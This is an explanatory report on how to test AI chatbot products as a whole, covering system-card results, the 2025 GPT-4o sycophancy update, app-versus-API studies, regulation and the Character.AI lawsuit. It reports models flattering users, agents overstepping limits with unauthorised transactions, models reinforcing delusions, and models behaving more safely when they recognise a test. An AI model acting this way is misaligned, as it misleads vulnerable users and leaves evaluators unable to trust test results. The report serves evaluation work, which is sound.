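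A tester can check how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running each case twice, once with an added statement that the conversation is a test. If the model behaves much more safely with the statement, its ordinary test scores deserve less confidence. If nothing changes, the model may be equally safe whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test every time. Comparing the results with a sample of real conversations about the same subject would help to distinguish these two explanations.

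### An order of work

A company with limited money could begin by running its existing safety tests through the app, with the real system prompt and several sets of memories, and comparing the results with those from the API. This takes days and needs no participants. The company should fix any faults it finds before recruiting people, so that participants aren't exposed to faults a script can detect.

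Next it could screen its surface cues in one factorial experiment, such as the one with 2,340 people, and count how many right and wrong answers people follow. It shouldn't drop a cue just because its effect isn't statistically significant. With 390 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so an estimate of 0.1 is compatible with no effect and with an effect of 0.24. That uncertainty might be acceptable for a recipe app, but the cue should stay on the list for an app that gives advice about medicines.

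The company can then spend most of its money on the riskiest combinations. If the voice looks dangerous with one model but not another, a new experiment with 3,120 people can test whether the difference is real. A field trial makes sense only for the few combinations that people will use for months and that could plausibly change their health, relationships or dependence on the app.

Testers also have to decide in advance which changes require a new test. A new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different way of storing memories should mean rerunning the text tests through the app. A new voice or face calls for another experiment with people, even if every word stays the same. A new model may call for one too, if its answers differ noticeably in accuracy, confidence or warmth from those in the original experiment. Changing a button's colour usually requires neither. Outside testers often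 don't know when a company has changed something, so they could send the same small set of questions through the app every week and investigate when the answers shift.

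## Who is responsible for testing the interface

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make both a model and the app most people use it through, so each could run every test described so far. Many other apps combine one company's model with another's interface, so neither company controls the whole product. The law gives the two companies different duties, few of which involve testing anything on users.

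### What the laboratories test

OpenAI raised the question of voice in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the safety report that accompanied the model. The card described testers who used language suggesting attachment to the model, such as "This is our last day together." ConductAtlas' *Emotional Over-Reliance and Anthropomorphization Risk* summarises the concern as unhealthy attachment to an expressive model, particularly among vulnerable people. OpenAI later ran the month-long trial with MIT, and in October 2025 it added sets of test questions on emotional reliance and mental health, with a language model grading the answers.

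OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports on longer conversations. A simulated user talks to the model about a mental health problem, self-harm or its attachment to the chatbot, and adapts to each reply. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. But a conversation with 19 good replies and one that encourages dependence would score 95%, even though the user might remember only the bad reply.

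OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, to make sure the model is safe by itself. When it tests whether the model deceives users, OpenAI also leaves out the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products. The tests for users under 18 are an exception, because OpenAI ran them with its protections for teenagers switched on.

The card gives results with and without one input component. Astra can send messages and buy things on a user's behalf, and a confirmation policy specifies when it must ask the user first. OpenAI put four models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and counted how often each did something it shouldn't.

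| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models and hardly changed Astra's. Sol and Luna swapped places, but the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance. A company choosing between Astra and Sol would make the same choice from either column, but from the first it would expect a much larger difference than its users would see.

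OpenAI also tests some products as a whole. In September 2026 it launched dots, agents that run on Astra, work in the background and contact the user through ChatGPT, email, text message or Slack. OpenAI tested Astra inside the software that runs dots and inside Codex, its coding product, and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour in both. In another test, dots had to complete a chain of tasks with changing limits on what they could do. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks in the middle of the chain from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, an increase that a test of single tasks would have missed.

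These tests score what the agent does. A confirmation request protects only users who read it, and someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Finding out how often people approve a bad request would take an experiment with people.

In the card's safety tests, images have their own heading, but voice and memory don't. OpenAI had tested its spoken product, GPT-Live, separately two months earlier. If OpenAI changes the text model that GPT-Live relies on for harder questions, the earlier voice tests will apply to a combination that users no longer have. OpenAI's newer mental health test doesn't fill this gap. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday worries as well as emergencies. The benchmark evaluates the AI's responses, but not their effect on the person.

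Anthropic tests for similar behaviours and publishes results on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also tests some models inside its own app. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harm.

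According to an earlier card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt, which doesn't apply to the API. A company that built a companion app on either model would have had to find the weakness itself, or read about it in the card, and then write its own instructions.

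Even a model's name can refer to a particular set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations by application. A test of the model without safeguards would give both the same score.

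Google's researchers have run some of the most relevant experiments with people, including the five-day trial of memory and the studies of manipulation. Google could use the results to decide which behaviours to count in its routine tests.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI had plenty of evidence from a real product when it made its best-known sycophancy mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

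OpenAI had checked the new version in four ways. Its offline evaluations, which put prepared questions to the model, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model and thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

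None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Other model-only tests might have done better, since the flattery was in the text and a test like Joy and Farhan's could have counted it.

The A/B test is just as awkward for people who want to test whole products. It used the real app and real users, but it favoured the worse version because it measured ratings, preferences and usage. Participants in later experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred sycophantic responses. OpenAI had already admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

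The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same preference for agreeable answers could therefore have influenced both the model's training and the test used to approve it.

Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem. This supports testing combinations, although the changes OpenAI describes were to how it improved the model, not to a voice or a screen.

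OpenAI first changed an input component, rewriting the system prompt on the Sunday after the release to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes to offer new versions to volunteers first. Volunteers would help only if OpenAI asked them about more than whether they liked the model.

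### What outsiders can test

Anyone with an account can test an app. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra improved on its predecessor in all six of its tests for users under 18. Both could be right, because OpenAI was comparing two models on deliberately difficult cases, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough for a 14-year-old.

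An outsider with only an account can't see which model answered, what instructions it received or how typical the test conversations were. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, got further through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gave it special access to compare their APIs with their apps. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI systems and 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic.

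The apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that point users to help. The banners are part of the interface, so a test through the API would miss them. Testing the app with simulated users can show whether a banner appears, but not whether a frightened person would call the number on it.

Transluce could not repeat the comparison for some older models, including GPT-4o, because the companies had removed them from their apps and offered them only through the API. Through the API, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Nobody outside the companies can now check how the older models would have behaved with the safeguards users had at the time. A company that withdraws a model could keep a working copy of the app for investigators.

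Under the agreements, companies can also share information about users without sharing their conversations. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce has published a template of the contracts, so other evaluators could ask for similar terms.

### Duties in Europe, California and China

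The European Union's AI Act separates models from systems. Since August 2025, it has required companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documents and to give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes harmful manipulation among these risks.

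The company that provides the finished system has other duties. Under Article 50, it must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company like OpenAI, which supplies both GPT-6 and ChatGPT, has both sets of duties. A small firm that builds a health app on GPT-6 normally has only the system duties.

The Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to covering the interface. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary typing dots are very unlikely to fall under the ban. A company that wanted to show that its product's persuasive voice had no such effect would need evidence of how people respond to it, but Article 5 doesn't require the company to run an experiment.

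Annex XII, which lists the information that model suppliers must give app builders, has a similar gap. It includes the model's intended tasks, the formats it accepts and what a builder needs to connect to it, but it does not specifically require safety results, such as how often the model gives in to pressure or how its answers change without the supplier's own system prompt. Suppliers must describe their evaluations in the documents they prepare for regulators, but app builders don't automatically receive those documents.

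California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, regulates the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company made the model. It took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is an AI. Operators must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

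The law doesn't require a safety test before release, and lawmakers dropped an earlier provision for regular outside audits. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. This count is hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise when a chatbot does more harm or gets better at noticing distress. People harmed by a violation can sue, which gives companies a reason to check that the required features work.

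The three-hour reminder is another surface cue, and no one is required to test whether it helps. A company can't withhold the reminder from a control group of minors, but it could randomly assign some minors to see it after one hour and others after three, then compare how long the two groups stay and how well they sleep.

China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally through text, images, sound or video. It would bar companies from designing these services to addict users or replace human contact, and would require them to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would have to carry out a safety assessment when they launched or added human-like features, or when they reached one million registered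 users.

Under that draft, a new feature could require a new assessment even if the model stayed the same, though the assessment would not necessarily include an experiment with users. Drafts can change before they take effect, so these provisions are better evidence of what the regulator wanted than of what a company must do now.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One question in a Florida court case was whether a chatbot app is a product whose maker can be liable for a defective design. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, along with the company's founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024.

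Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human and to draw users into dependent and sexualised relationships, that the app did not check users' ages, and that it gave users no adequate way to report or exclude harmful content. She alleged that these choices contributed to her son's death. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects what the characters write.

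On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A judge at this point in a case assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death.

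The distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses doesn't match the distinction between its interface and its model. An age check is part of the interface, so a model-only test would never reveal that it was missing. A character's claim to be a real person is in the model's text, but Garcia treated that human-likeness as a design choice too. A company that wanted evidence of a careful design would therefore need to test both the model's text and the interface.

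The judge also let Garcia continue with a claim against Google as the maker of a component, based on her allegation that Google helped integrate its technology into the app. If courts accept this theory, a model supplier that helps build a customer's app may share responsibility for the result.

No trial tested either theory, because Garcia and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google on undisclosed terms. By then Character Technologies had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The 2025 ruling doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers can cite it.

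More than two parties can shape a product. On Character.AI, users can also create characters, including ones that present themselves as therapists. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes testing five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters through open-ended conversations. A character's description is part of the model's input, and a member of the public may have written it, so neither the model's supplier nor the app's maker could have tested it in advance. The app's maker can still test new characters automatically before recommending them.

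### When different companies make the model and the app

Suppose a small company builds a voice app that answers questions about medicines, using a model it reaches through an API. The model's supplier can test how the model behaves under pressure and can retrain it, but it doesn't know how the app sounds or who uses it. The small company can change the prompt, memory and voice and can recruit users, but it can't retrain the model or see why it changed. Here is one way to divide the tests:

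| What to test | Who should test it | What the other company needs to share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to scripted pressure and in long conversations | Model supplier | Failures seen in the app, with private details removed |
| The same conversations with the app's prompt and memories | App builder | The exact model version, the supplier's own safety instructions, and scores with and without them |
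| Whether the model receives the right medicine name from speech | App builder, or the supplier of the speech software | Which names the software confuses, and how it signals doubt |
| Whether users follow wrong answers, with and without the voice | App builder | Typical wrong answers from the model, for use in the experiment |
| Whether an update has changed the results | Both | Notice of the change, and access to the old version for comparison |

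Scores with and without the supplier's safety instructions would be especially useful. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases with the confirmation policy and 38.0% without it. A builder who read only the first figure and then wrote a prompt without such a policy could underestimate the rate about fivefold. Suppliers already have such figures for their own apps, so sharing them would take little effort.

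Builders also have information they would rather not share, such as system prompts that may be trade secrets and users' private conversations about medicines. A builder could instead give the supplier a test account that runs the prompt without displaying it, and pass on patterns of failure, as the laboratories did for Transluce. For example, it could report that the model overlooks the second source of acetaminophen when a user names a medicine by its brand, without revealing who asked.

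Running an experiment with users is the hardest part for a small company. Testing one voice with 780 people would cost about $6,000 at the invented price of $8 a session, not counting study design and analysis. If 50 apps use the same standard voice, it makes more sense for the company that sells the voice to run a large experiment with several models and publish how often people followed right and wrong answers. Each builder could then run a smaller check for anything unusual about its own users, such as poor eyesight or a serious illness.

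The two companies should also agree on who tests the finished app. A contract could require the builder to run an agreed set of conversations through the app before launch, and the supplier to investigate any failures that also occur through the API without the app's prompt. If a failure disappears when the builder removes its prompt, the builder has to fix it. If a failure occurs only when people hear the answer, the builder may need to change the voice or ask the supplier for answers that put the warning first.

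A model update could invalidate all of this testing. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the builder may learn of the change only when users complain. Even two weeks' notice, with both versions available, would let the builder run its scripted tests on each and decide whether the answers had changed enough to require another experiment with people.
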